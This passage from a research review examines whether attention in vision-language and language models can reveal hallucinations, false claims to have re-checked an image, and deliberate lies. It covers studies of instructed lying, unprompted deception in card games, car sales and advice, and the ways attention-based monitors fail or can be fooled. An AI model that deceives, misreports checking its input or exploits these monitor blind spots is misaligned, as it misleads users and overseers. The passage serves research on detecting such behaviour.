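Models sometimes answer wrongly when their attention is focused and correctly when it is scattered. When asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma concentrated its attention in one cluster on the dog and wrongly answered no. LLaVA-1.5 counted four baseball players in a picture of three, giving its answer a probability of 0.92, although its attention formed three clusters. In about 15% of the LLaVA-1.5 errors that Mann and colleagues examined, attention was tightly focused on the right object. In about 22% of the correct cases it was scattered, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy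 day. If focused attention helps with some questions and not with others, the relationship can disappear when researchers combine the questions.

Mixing question types does not fully explain the missing link, because the shape measures also had AUROCs between 0.501 and 0.505 for the three models on POPE alone, which only asks whether an object is in the picture. A similar cancellation may occur within POPE, because half of its questions are about absent objects. A model that correctly says there is no microwave has no microwave to focus on, so scattered attention could accompany a correct "no" as well as a wrong "yes".

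A network trained on the attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 did better than entropy and cluster counts, reaching an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE. A probe on the hidden state of the best single layer reached 0.956. The maps therefore contain information about correctness that entropy and cluster counts don't capture, but they seem to contain much less than the hidden state does.

The gap between the attention network and the hidden-state probes may be partly due to how the attention network was trained. It had 18,432 inputs and, if it used the same data split as the probes, only about 600 training examples. Its inputs were also averaged across all the heads in each layer. The advantage of hidden states also varied between models, since the best single-layer probe on PaliGemma scored only 0.738.

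Mann and colleagues also covered the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They conclude that the models need attention to extract information from the picture, but the shape of the attention does not show whether they will interpret it correctly. Because they report no comparison with random patches, it is unclear how much of the loss came from covering those particular patches rather than from hiding almost a third of the picture.

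*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is not an independent replication of the first paper. It shares all seven of the first paper's authors and reports the same three models, the same 3,090 items, the same two correlations and the same losses from masking. Some other figures differ. For example, the hidden-state probe on PaliGemma scores 0.834 on the open-ended questions in one paper and 0.738 in the other.

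### Word position and repetition

Word position can also distort the positive results. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) examined attention in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 5,000 COCO photographs, using layers 5 to 18, the same range as SVAR. They found that attention to the image falls as a description goes on. One likely reason is that each new word adds a token that competes for attention. They also found that invented objects tend to come later than real ones. Pooling all the words can therefore make it look as if the model attends less to invented objects, even when it doesn't.

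The invented figures below show how this can happen.

| Part of the description | Real objects | Their average image attention | Invented objects | Their average image attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 80 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Second half | 20 | 0.10 | 40 | 0.12 |
| Whole description | 100 | 0.26 | 50 | 0.16 |

In each half, invented objects receive slightly more attention than real ones. Over the whole description, the average for real objects is (80 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.10) / 100 = 0.26, and the average for invented objects is (10 × 0.32 + 40 × 0.12) / 50 = 0.16. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because most real objects are in the first half, where all objects get more attention.

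Suppose every object's attention is close to the average for its group, and a monitor flags all objects below 0.20. The monitor would flag everything in the second half and nothing else. It would still look like a useful detector, because it would catch 40 of the 50 inventions and wrongly flag only 20 of the 100 real objects.

Zohrabi and colleagues found the same reversal in their data. Real objects received more attention overall, but at most positions invented objects received as much or more. Repetition explains much of the remaining difference. Descriptions repeat real objects more often than invented ones, and the model attends less to the picture on later mentions, which lowers the average for real objects. When the researchers compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference largely disappeared.

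In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well position alone detects invented objects. They scored each object by how many tokens came before it in the description, treating later objects as more likely to be invented. They compared this score with SVAR and with PAS, which measures attention to the model's own earlier words. They used only first mentions and chose the attention layers separately for each model. The table gives AUROCs for descriptions of 5,000 COCO photographs.

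| Model | SVAR | PAS | Position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.834 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 0.814 | 0.834 | 0.832 |
| InstructBLIP, 7 billion | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.885 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.739 |
| InternVL2, 8 billion | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.762 | 0.749 | 0.722 |

On the first three models, which are older, counting tokens works about as well as measuring attention. On the other three, SVAR scores 4 to 5 points higher than counting tokens, so attention may add some information beyond the token count there.

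Similar scores don't prove that the detectors rely on position, so Chen and colleagues tested this by editing the descriptions. For objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later, they deleted all the preceding sentences, which moved the objects to the start. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with generic text unrelated to the picture, which removed the content but kept the objects in roughly the same place. Comparing the two versions, they estimated that on the larger LLaVA-1.5, position accounted for about 93% of the change in SVAR's scores and 98% of the change in PAS's.

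They also gave the model a blank grey picture and the description it had written for the real picture. A detector that depends on the picture should fail here. On the larger LLaVA-1.5, SVAR and PAS did almost as well as before, while detectors based on word probabilities dropped to chance or below. Results for the other models were mostly similar, but in a few cases a detector responded to both position and the picture.

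The shortcut failed when Chen and colleagues asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, because its inventions then appeared nearer the start of the description. SVAR and PAS performed close to chance on the larger LLaVA-1.5 under this instruction, although the size of the effect varied between models. Someone with poor sight might reasonably give such an instruction to learn about details that are easy to miss.

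### How both sets of results can be true

Position helps explain why the choice of layers matters. Zohrabi and colleagues found that image attention in the first ten layers of LLaVA-1.5 drops quickly as the description goes on, while in the last ten it stays fairly steady. An average over late layers should therefore contain little information about position. This would explain why Wang and colleagues found no difference in layers 20 to 27, although Jiang and colleagues had built a working detector from layers 5 to 18. The effect of position is also consistent with the surprisingly good performance of PAS in the first layer. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues interpreted high attention to earlier words as a sign that the model relies on its own text, but a later word also has more words before it to attend to.

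Averaging over heads hides information that a trained classifier can use. Zohrabi and colleagues built a detector that receives separate attention measurements from each of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads, along with measures of the model's confidence in the word. To stop it from learning the position shortcut, they trained it on data in which real and invented objects were equally common at each position and number of repetitions. A second, very small network estimates the probability that an object is real from its position and repetitions alone. They combine the two as

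p = f g / (f g + (1 − f)(1 − g))

where f is the first network's probability that the object is real and g is the second network's. If f is 0.3 and g is 0.9, as it might be for an object near the start, p is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. If g is 0.6, as it might be for a later object, p is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or about 0.39.

The complete detector had an AUROC of 0.935, which fell to 0.828 without attention. Position and repetition alone scored 0.817, so attention accounts for most of the improvement over that baseline. Without position and repetition, the detector still scored 0.921, but attention changes with position and can reveal it, which weakens this evidence. In a better test, the researchers also balanced the test data so that position no longer helped, and the first network scored 0.877.

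Even this detector performed poorly when Zohrabi and colleagues reversed the usual order by selecting invented objects from near the start of descriptions and real objects from near the end. It classified 62.3% of the objects correctly. A classifier with ordinary training classified 52.7% correctly, barely better than guessing.

The result also depends on which unit of text a study evaluates. An object name implies that the object is in the picture, so a detector can check whether any region supports it. A "no" or a number is harder to link to a region, and Mann and colleagues averaged attention over the whole answer. This may be one reason several detectors in the previous section did worse on POPE than on descriptions.

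The location of attention can also be useful when its total amount is not. Wang and colleagues found that the amount of attention didn't distinguish real objects from invented ones, but they still used attention to choose which three patches to decode. *Beyond the Global Scores* also uses location, by measuring whether attention forms compact clusters. But Mann and colleagues didn't find location useful when they reduced it to a single number for each layer and applied that number to questions of every kind.

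The main reason is probably that attention can only be expected to reveal errors in which the model doesn't attend to the evidence, not those in which it attends to the evidence but interprets it wrongly. *Seeing but Not Believing* compared attention inside and outside regions that people had marked as the evidence for an answer, and found that deep layers favoured the marked regions even when the answer was wrong. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) found much the same when VLMs read text presented as an image, although some models, mainly from the GLM family, attended slightly less to the evidence when they made a mistake. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model attended strongly to all five circles of an altered Audi logo but answered "4", the number in the real logo.

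Chen and colleagues provide some direct evidence for this distinction by checking whether the model would still produce each invented object's name when given a grey picture instead of the real one. If it would, the invention probably came from language. Detectors that use a model's internal values, including SVAR and PAS, were clearly better than word probabilities at finding these inventions, but had no consistent advantage on inventions that depended on the picture. In the model tested, though, SVAR and PAS largely track a word's position in the text, so they may find the inventions that come from language because those come late, not because the model stopped attending to the picture.

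### Disagreements that remain

Studies disagree about how attention to invented objects is distributed. *Beyond the Global Scores* finds it scattered, whereas Wang and colleagues show it settling on particular regions, as it does for real objects. Both used the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and COCO photographs. The layers they examined may again explain the difference, because the dispersion score was less accurate in later layers than in layers 6 to 12. But Wang and colleagues rely on example heatmaps for this point. Chen and colleagues did not test the dispersion score, so nobody has shown how much of the score's accuracy comes from position.

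The studies also disagree about whether attention to the evidence is weaker when a model gets the answer wrong. In the counting tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, attention to the counted parts was clearly higher for correct answers, but *Magnifying What Matters* found only a modest gap. Counting may require attention to every part, while a model can find a line of text and still misread it. No study has compared counting and reading using the same model and measure.

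Whether models appear to misread or guess more often depends on the test. Covering attended patches suggests misreading is about twice as common as guessing, while sorting words by the image's effect on them suggests guessing is more common. The proportion matters because it limits how many errors a monitor could detect from attention. If two thirds of inventions come from patches the model did attend to, even a perfect measure of whether the model looked would miss most of them.

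The most important gap concerns the trained detectors that use each head separately, which score best. Balancing the data shows that they do not depend only on position, but they could still be learning other patterns in how models write. Models may invent some objects, such as chairs, more often than others, and a classifier given thousands of attention values could partly recognise which word the model is writing. Chen and colleagues left trained classifiers out of their comparison. Running one on a grey picture with the original description would show whether it responds to how the model uses the picture. If its accuracy hardly changed, it would be detecting descriptions that are likely to contain errors, without checking them against what the model processed.

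## When a model says it looked, can attention show whether it did?

VLMs often write "based on the image" before an answer, or "let me check the figure again" in the middle of their reasoning, as if they had just looked at the picture. Unless a model can call a tool that crops or enlarges the picture, it has no separate step of looking that these phrases could describe. The image tokens stay in its input the whole time, and the model uses them to the extent that its attention heads take information from them and this affects the next word. "Checking again" can only mean that the words that follow depend on the picture more than they otherwise would.

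### Descriptions of images that were never supplied

The plainest false claims of this kind come from *MIRAGE*, which sent models 200 questions about pictures with no picture attached. The questions, written for the paper and called Phantom-0, are spread evenly across 20 categories, from brain scans to number plates. When asked for the number on a plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. When asked how big a crowd was, it reported ninety-eight people.

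A response counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed any doubt. Leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. For most of them, the rate rose to 90–100% when the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence.

Many answers given without a picture are also correct. As the first section mentioned, four models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were removed. Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses, because most questions are multiple-choice or yes/no. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%, and the model kept 57%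 of its accuracy above that level.

A convincing explanation is no better evidence that a model looked at an image than a correct answer is. The researchers trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading VLMs and scored more than 10% above the average radiologist. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

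A program can catch all of this without monitoring attention. If nobody supplied a picture, the input contains no image tokens, and the program can count them before the model starts to write. It has to check the input itself because the surrounding text can be misleading. Models in chat apps admitted more often than models used through programming interfaces that the picture was missing, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message removed most of this difference.

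### Images that are present but unused

The harder case is a model that receives a picture and answers as it would have without one. *MIRAGE* proposes comparing a model's responses to the same kind of question with and without the image. If the responses hardly change, the image is not determining them.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used this comparison to label individual responses. They ran each question with and without its picture, then labelled the response written with the picture. They labelled it mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words (a similarity above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means the same mix of words), and not mirage-like if the model said without the picture that it could not answer or was unsure. They left out ambiguous cases, such as a confident answer without the picture that differed from the answer with it.

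These labels are only a rough guide to whether the model used the picture. Suppose a model is asked how many burners the hob in a photograph has, and it writes "The hob has four burners" both with and without the photograph. The response counts as mirage-like, even if the model counted the burners when it had the photograph. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model may admit that it can't see a missing picture and still ignore the picture when there is one.

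The researchers then trained probes to predict the labels from the model's internal values during the run with the picture. They used hidden states, attention head outputs, and the output of the step after attention in each layer, separately and combined. They did not use attention weights. A head's output also depends on the value vectors, so it can change even if the attention weights stay the same. The study therefore doesn't show whether the image's share of attention differs between the two kinds of response.

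A probe trained on such data could also succeed by recognising wording, because questions that produce mirages may cover different topics from those that don't, and the responses may use different words. To limit this, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. When one version produced a mirage-like response and another did not, the two formed a training pair with the same picture and nearly the same question. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on these pairs, with three benchmarks combined. Guessing would score 50%.

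| Model | Words of the response only | Hidden states | Attention outputs | Hidden states, with-image minus without-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5, 2 billion parameters | 64.9 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 52.2 | 61.2 | 64.3 | 77.4 |

When the researchers trained on all labelled examples instead of the pairs, a simple classifier that used only the response's words scored 75.7% for Ovis and 72.8% for Qwen, while the hidden-state probes scored 71.4% and 59.0%. Without the pairs, it would be hard to argue that the probes detected anything beyond the wording.

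The figures for attention outputs are probably too high, because each is the best test result among all the heads and layers. With so many candidates and a test set of at most about 100 examples, some would score well by chance. The datasets are also small, with only 164 responses in the pairs for Ovis.

The probes in the last column score much higher but are of little use to a monitor. They use the difference between the model's internal values with and without the picture, so they need a second run for every response. Anyone with both runs can compare the two answers directly, which is how the researchers made the labels. For a monitor that sees only the normal run, the relevant accuracies are those between 61% and 74%.

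Replacing the picture with one of a five-burner hob can distinguish a model that counted four burners from one that assumed them, which removing the picture can't do.

### Swapping the picture during a check

In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used such replacements to test models that say they are checking the picture again. They made 800 pairs of similar pictures, mostly diagrams, charts and exam figures, in which a small difference changes the correct answer. In one pair, an angle is 60° in the original and 50° in the replacement. Both pictures in a pair have the same resolution, so they should produce the same number of image tokens. Five volunteers examined 50 pairs each and found the important difference every time.

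The test, VisualSwap, has four steps:

1. The model receives the original picture and a question, and writes out its reasoning.
2. The researchers add a sentence that begins "Wait, let me check the figure again" and gives avoiding errors as the reason.
3. They replace the picture and recompute the whole sequence, so that nothing from the original remains except what the model wrote about it.
4. The model continues its response from the added sentence.

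A model that used the picture after this sentence should detect that its earlier reasoning no longer fits. In a second condition, the researchers ended the model's response and had the user write "Check the image again and re-examine." Both conditions were meant to have the same replacement picture and earlier reasoning.

All 15 open models did worse after the swap, with average drops of 18 to 60 percentage points. The table gives the accuracy of the four that Shi and colleagues studied in most detail. "Thinking" versions have learned to write long reasoning before they answer.

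| Qwen3-VL version | Original picture, no swap | Replacement picture, no swap | Swap, model's own check | Swap, user's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, instruct | 69.1 | 67.5 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| 8 billion, thinking | 76.0 | 75.8 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| 235 billion, instruct | 81.1 | 82.8 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| 235 billion, thinking | 88.8 | 84.4 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

The largest thinking model scored 84.4% on the replacement pictures without a swap. With a swap, its accuracy fell about 50 points to 34.1%, then recovered fully to 85.4% after the user's instruction. The paper gives 88.8% as the model's accuracy on the replacements, but that figure matches its results for the original pictures.

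The models didn't choose to write the added sentence, but they often write similar ones. The two thinking models do so unprompted in 93% and 97% of their responses, and the two instruct models do so in 87% and 91% when a system prompt asks them to reflect. When Shi and colleagues instead swapped the picture at one of the model's own sentences of this kind, the largest thinking model scored 35.3%, and the other three models scored lower than they had with the added sentence.

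The failures also happen when the difference is obvious. When the replacement was a completely unrelated picture, the largest thinking model noticed the change in 35.6% of cases after its own check and in 98.3% after the user's instruction. The model seems to follow its earlier text. On the geometry problems, it scored 58.5% when the researchers kept only the first quarter of its reasoning and 22.5% when they kept all of it. It repeated the same mistake in 72 of the 80 cases where it answered wrongly both before and after the swap.

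A new turn in the conversation does not restore accuracy by itself. An empty user turn, with only the opening and closing markers and no message, raised the largest thinking model's score only to 37.9%. An alert inside the model's own response, saying that the image had failed a check and needed inspection, raised it to 47.8%. Both scores were still far below the score with a real instruction from the user.

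### Attention before and after the check

To explain these results, Shi and colleagues sampled 100 cases and measured how much attention went to the image during the 100 tokens before and after each intervention, averaged over all the heads in a layer. The table shows the results for the largest thinking model.

| Layer | Own check, before | Own check, after | User's instruction, before | User's instruction, after |
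|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 1.10 | 1.96 | 0.50 | 2.49 |
| 55 | 1.35 | 2.41 | 0.65 | 2.85 |
| 56 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.28 |
| 57 | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.21 |

The paper's formula defines each value as a fraction of a head's total attention, so none should exceed 1, but many do. The values are probably percentages, although the paper gives no unit. If so, the image received less than 3% of the attention in each of these layers even when the model answered 85.4% of the questions correctly. A monitor that treated any share below, say, 5% as a sign that the model hadn't looked would have flagged nearly everything.

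At layer 55, attention to the image rose by almost four fifths after the model's own check, although Shi and colleagues call the change negligible and conclude that the model acts without looking. Attention rose by about twice as many points after the user's instruction, but more than half of that difference arose because it started lower. The levels afterwards were much closer than the increases, and at layer 57 they were almost identical (1.20 and 1.21).

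The starting points should be identical if the preceding text was the same, because a token can't attend to later ones. In the instruct version of this model they were similar, at 1.42 and 1.34 in layer 55. In the thinking version, one was twice the other, so either the preceding text or the sampled cases probably differed. One possible reason is that the model's own check interrupts its reasoning, whereas the user's instruction comes after its final answer. Because the starting points differed, the size of the increase is not a reliable measure of how much each intervention redirected attention.

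Comparing the two versions of the model further weakens the link between attention to the image and noticing the swap. The instruct version's attention to the image reached 2.64 at layer 55 after its own check, only slightly above the thinking version's 2.41, but its accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 34.1%. If the amount of attention largely determined whether a model noticed the swap, two versions with such similar attention should not differ in accuracy by 27 points.

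Shi and colleagues also ran a causal test in which they doubled the attention weights on the image tokens in every head and layer while the smaller models continued after their own check. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 54.5% for the instruct version and from 36.6% to 54.8% for the thinking version. This is the study's best evidence that too little attention to the image contributes to the failure. However, the thinking version scored 75.8% on the replacement pictures without a swap, so doubling its attention recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, which limits how much attention can explain. Shi and colleagues did not report this test for the 235-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy fell the most of the four.

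*Reflect to Inform* (2026) describes a model trained to re-examine pictures. Before this training, the model's attention to the image faded as its reasoning grew longer. Afterward, attention rose sharply in the passages where the model reconsidered its answer. This suggests that a phrase such as "let me check" can accompany a real change in attention, but a rise alone doesn't show that the picture affected what the model wrote next. In VisualSwap, attention also rose, but the model usually kept its old answer.

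### From group averages to single answers

A monitor would have to decide whether an individual claim to have checked was true. Average attention levels don't show how well it could do this, because that depends on how much the levels vary from case to case. At layer 55, the averages after the two interventions were 2.41 and 2.85. If the values in both groups followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, attention would separate the groups with an AUROC of about 0.73. With a standard deviation of 2, the AUROC would be about 0.56, barely better than guessing. Shi and colleagues don't report the variation or an AUROC.

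Even a high AUROC between the two groups could be misleading, because the groups differ in who asked for the check. A detector could learn to recognise a user's instruction instead of real use of the picture. A better test would compare answers within the failing condition. The largest thinking model had originally solved 675 of the 800 problems, and after the swap and its own check it got 228 of these right and 447 wrong. If attention to the image rose clearly more in the 228 than in the 447, it might serve as a test of individual answers. The published attention figures don't separate these cases.

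Such a monitor would also need a baseline. Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *SPD-Faith Bench* that Qwen2.5-VL's attention to the image declines steadily as its reasoning gets longer. The same amount of attention could therefore be high for the end of a long response and low for the beginning of a short one. Comparing attention just before and just after the claim partly solves this, but in VisualSwap attention rose on average even in the failures, so the monitor couldn't accept just any rise. It would need a threshold for each model, set using cases where swapping the image had already shown whether the model used it.

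A threshold set this way could become unreliable if developers followed Shi and colleagues' other suggestion of rewarding attention to the image during training.

### Looking at the right place and misdescribing it

A monitor could also check where the attention goes. If a model says that it compared two cups, its attention should fall on both. *SPD-Faith Bench* tests such comparisons with 3,000 pairs of photographs. Each pair has between one and five differences, where an object has changed colour, moved or disappeared. Knowing what kitchens or streets usually contain gives a model little help in finding the differences, because both photographs show nearly the same scene.

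The 12 models in the study often described differences that weren't there. On pairs with several differences, GLM-4.5V did best, but only 58.3% of the differences it described matched real ones, as judged by GPT-4o. Some models also contradicted themselves when the researchers asked whether two photographs were the same and then whether they were different. GPT-4o did so for 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones.

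Lv and colleagues compared some of these errors with attention maps. In some cases, the maps showed almost no attention on the changed region, and the model appeared to guess. A monitor might catch those errors. In other cases, the model attended to the right region but its text was still wrong. In one pair of photographs, the food had changed and the attention maps highlighted it, but the model wrote that the pictures were identical. A monitor that checked only where the model attended would have counted the maps as support for this false statement.

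They call this "seeing but lying", but the maps aren't evidence that the model misreported the food deliberately. It may have attended to the food in both pictures without registering the difference. The maps show which tokens the model drew on, not what it extracted from them, so they don't prove that it "saw" the change, contrary to what Lv and colleagues claim. *Seeing but Not Believing* found the same pattern in the main families of VLMs, so these examples are probably not peculiar to one model. But *SPD-Faith Bench* doesn't count how often the pattern occurs, so its results can't be used to estimate what share of false comparisons a monitor based on location would miss.

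Some of the errors may arise after the attention step. In each layer, a second step then transforms every token's hidden state without moving information between tokens. Lv and colleagues measured how much each step changed the hidden states. The attention step changed them by similar amounts whether or not the model's answers were consistent, but the second step changed them much more when the answers conflicted. This correlation does not show that the second step caused the contradictions. If the second step did cause them, no measure of attention weights in that layer could reveal the error, because the weights are fixed before that step begins.

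Lv and colleagues also made a second kind of map, which works like the logit lens and shows how strongly the final hidden state at each image token favours a particular word. When a model wrongly called a bus purple, attention covered the bus broadly, but the map for "purple" was scattered. For a correctly described cake, the two maps largely overlapped. This is similar to Wang and colleagues' check of attended patches in the previous section. A statement such as "the two pictures are identical" is harder to check this way because no patch should decode to "identical". The monitor would have to find the food in both pictures, decode what the model represents at each place, and compare the results.

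## Can attention tell a lie from a mistake?

If a model attends to the right part of a picture but describes it wrongly, it may have misread that part or deliberately misreported it. Almost all the evidence on deliberate misreports comes from text. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) notes that the field lacks standard benchmarks for deception by models that also take images.

### Why a liar usually has to read

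Suppose a model summarises a surveyor's report that says a house's roof leaks above the stairs. To lie about the leak by writing "the roof is sound", the model must usually have processed the sentence that mentions it. Similarly, the lying model in the first section presumably had to attend to the knife that it called a spoon. High attention to the sentence about the leak is therefore consistent with an accurate summary, an honest mistake or a lie.

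Low attention to the report doesn't rule out deception either. A model told to praise every house could write "the roof is sound" without drawing on the report. Whether this is a lie is debatable, since the model may never have registered the leak, but its attention would look the same as if it had invented the claim by accident.

Omissions are harder to detect, because a monitor reads the attention weights at the words a model writes, and here the model writes nothing about the leak. The monitor could instead look for passages that receive a lot of attention but don't appear in the summary. But an honest summary also leaves out most of its source, and the model may attend to a passage only to judge that it is unimportant. Deleting the sentence about the leak and running the model again would be a more informative causal test. If the model overlooked the sentence, the summary should hardly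 change. If the summary describes the roof only after the deletion, the sentence was affecting what the model wrote, though the test would not show why.

A model can also answer from prior assumptions instead of the report. If the house is new, it might write "the roof is sound" because new roofs rarely leak. Attention is most promising in this case, because the claim doesn't come from the report's sentence about the roof, so attention to that sentence may be unusually low. A flag would correctly mark the claim as ungrounded, but it wouldn't show whether the model knowingly overrode the report or never took in its contents.

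### What attention does when a model follows an instruction to lie

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, instructed Llama-3.1-8B to lie when answering factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. At the question mark, the logit lens showed that the later layers strongly favoured "Canberra", the correct answer. At the few formatting tokens between the question and the answer, the layers favoured wrong cities such as Sydney and Perth. The model then answered "Melbourne", so it had represented the correct answer before it gave a false one.

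The researchers then blocked attention between particular tokens. The formatting tokens attended to "Australia" around layer 10 and to words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12, and blocking either route disrupted the lie. The last token before the answer received the result around layer 13. The model needed the country's name even to give a plausible wrong city, which supports the argument that a model has to read its input to lie about it, although here it was recalling a fact and not reporting on a document.

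Measuring a model's attention to the word "lie" in its prompt adds little for a monitor. Anyone who can read the prompt can already see the instruction to lie, and a model that deceives without being told to has no such word to attend to.

Only a few attention heads mattered much for these lies. Huan and colleagues selected heads one at a time, each time adding the one that most reduced lying when switched off along with those already selected. They used questions that the model rarely got wrong when it answered honestly. Switching off 12 of the 1,024 heads reduced false answers to roughly the rate of ordinary mistakes. In one example, the model was asked for made-up answers about Jeff Bezos and called him a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads off, it responded to the same request by describing him as the founder of Amazon.

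Switching off a head removes everything it passes on, so the experiment shows that these heads help produce the lie, but not that their attention weights differ when the model lies. The heads may also help carry out the instruction, in which case they might matter less when a model deceives for another reason.

Huan and colleagues found that hidden states for mistakes were generally closer to those for correct answers than hidden states for lies were. However, only the prompts that produced lies included an instruction to lie, so the difference may reflect the instruction.

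*Representations in Motion* (2026) includes cases where a model is told to lie but fails to. These failed lies grouped with the successful ones along the direction that separates honest prompts from lying prompts, so that direction seems to track the context of deception regardless of what the model writes. A second direction grouped the failed lies with the honest answers, and a classifier could tell the three conditions apart with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Hidden states may therefore contain signals of both the deceptive context and the lie itself, but a detector trained only on honest and lying prompts could easily learn only the context.

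### Deception that nobody asked for

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) built five settings in which a model gains by deceiving another party but is not instructed to. A program labels each outcome by comparing the model's action with information the other party cannot see.

| Setting | What the model knows | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Its own cards | Claiming a rank that doesn't match the cards it plays |
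| Maze guide, paid per instruction | The whole maze | Recommending a move that is not on a shortest path |
| Financial adviser, paid by commission | Returns, risks and commissions | Recommending the product that pays the adviser most and is worst for the investor |
| Used-car seller | A list of defects | Concealing the defect that the buyer asks about |
| Job candidate | Whether it has a better offer | Claiming a higher competing offer |

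In the last two settings, the prompt lists the deceptive move among the available actions, so the model doesn't have to think of it.

The four open models in the study have 7 to 20 billion parameters and write out their reasoning before they act. To find where deception becomes likely, Merrill and Srivastava cut off a model's reasoning after a given sentence and had the model continue from there 50 times. The share of continuations that end in deception is the deception rate at that sentence. If the rate is 0.20 after one sentence and 0.64 after the next, the second sentence raised it by 0.44. The researchers call any rise of more than 0.30 a deceptive commitment juncture, and any fall of more than 0.30 an honest one. The standard error of the difference between two rates is at most about 0.10, so few such jumps should be due to chance.

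They applied this to 100,000 pieces of reasoning, half of them deceptive. They first searched for the region where the rate crossed one half, then tested more sentences around the largest jump. This meant testing about 14 or 15 sentences per piece. Depending on the model, between 16.0% and 58.2% of the deceptive pieces contained a deceptive juncture, which on average fell somewhat past the middle of the piece. The rest had no single jump large enough to count, so a monitor that looks for sudden decisions would miss many deceptions even if it found every juncture.

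### The attention features and how well they work

The researchers measured attention at the last token of each sentence. Their "grounding" features have the same form as the ratio in Lookback Lens, but they compare the average weight per token in the current sentence with the average in earlier text, which can be the preceding sentence, a longer recent passage or everything before the current sentence. A value above 0.5 means the current sentence receives more attention per token than the earlier text.

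"Concentration" features measure how narrowly attention is focused, for example by its entropy or the largest weight on any earlier token. "Transition" features measure how these values change. If grounding was 0.60 at the previous sentence and is now 0.75, the transition is 0.15. Other transition features compare the current value with the highest or lowest so far. The researchers summarised each feature over all heads and layers and gave the results to a classifier made of many small decision trees. They trained it on four settings and tested it on the fifth. The table gives average AUROCs for detecting deceptive junctures.

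| Features | GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the current sentence | 0.482 | 0.491 | 0.544 | 0.542 |
| Words in all the reasoning so far | 0.473 | 0.470 | 0.530 | 0.490 |
| Final-layer hidden state | 0.645 | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.653 |
| Concentration | 0.628 | 0.573 | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Grounding | 0.672 | 0.648 | 0.721 | 0.693 |
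| Changes in grounding | 0.674 | 0.638 | 0.720 | 0.715 |
| All attention features | 0.673 | 0.641 | 0.729 | 0.707 |
| Attention and compressed hidden state | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.728 |

Attention did better than the hidden state on three of the four models, by 1.5 to 5.4 points, and worse on Llama, by 6.4 points. The comparison may understate how well hidden states work, because the researchers tested only the final layer. In experiments by Huan and colleagues, the same family of models formed its lies mainly in layers 10 to 15 of 32.

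The word-based features performed close to chance because each setting has its own vocabulary. A classifier that learns to look for "commission" doesn't help in a card game. But counting words is a weak way to use the text. When Merrill and Srivastava showed people the reasoning up to just before a deceptive juncture, a majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases. This rose to 78.7% when the extract included the juncture sentence. A language model that read the reasoning might therefore do much better than the word counts, and perhaps better than attention, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

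The attention features also detected honest junctures, with AUROCs of 0.660 to 0.711, compared with 0.641 to 0.729 for deceptive ones. They seem to respond when a model decides what to do, whether or not the decision is deceptive. In one card game, the juncture sentence began "Putting it all together", which could just as well introduce an honest move. A lie detector would have to tell the two kinds of juncture apart, and Merrill and Srivastava report no test of whether attention can do this.

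Some of the signal could also come from position. Junctures tend to occur in the second half of the reasoning, and attention to earlier text changes as the text grows longer. In the studies of image descriptions, position alone explained much of the apparent success of two attention scores. The study of junctures has no baseline that uses only sentence position.

Most importantly for checking descriptions, these features don't compare what a model says with its source. "Grounding" here means attention to the sentence the model is writing. In the used-car setting, the seller's list of defects is the source, and the reply to the buyer is the description. No feature singles out attention to that list, so the results can't show whether a seller that conceals an oil leak attends to the leak entry as much as an honest seller does.

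The labels don't separate lies from mistakes either. A maze guide that recommends a poor move because it misread its instructions is labeled deceptive. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their labels track actions, not intent.

### Replacing the output of a few heads

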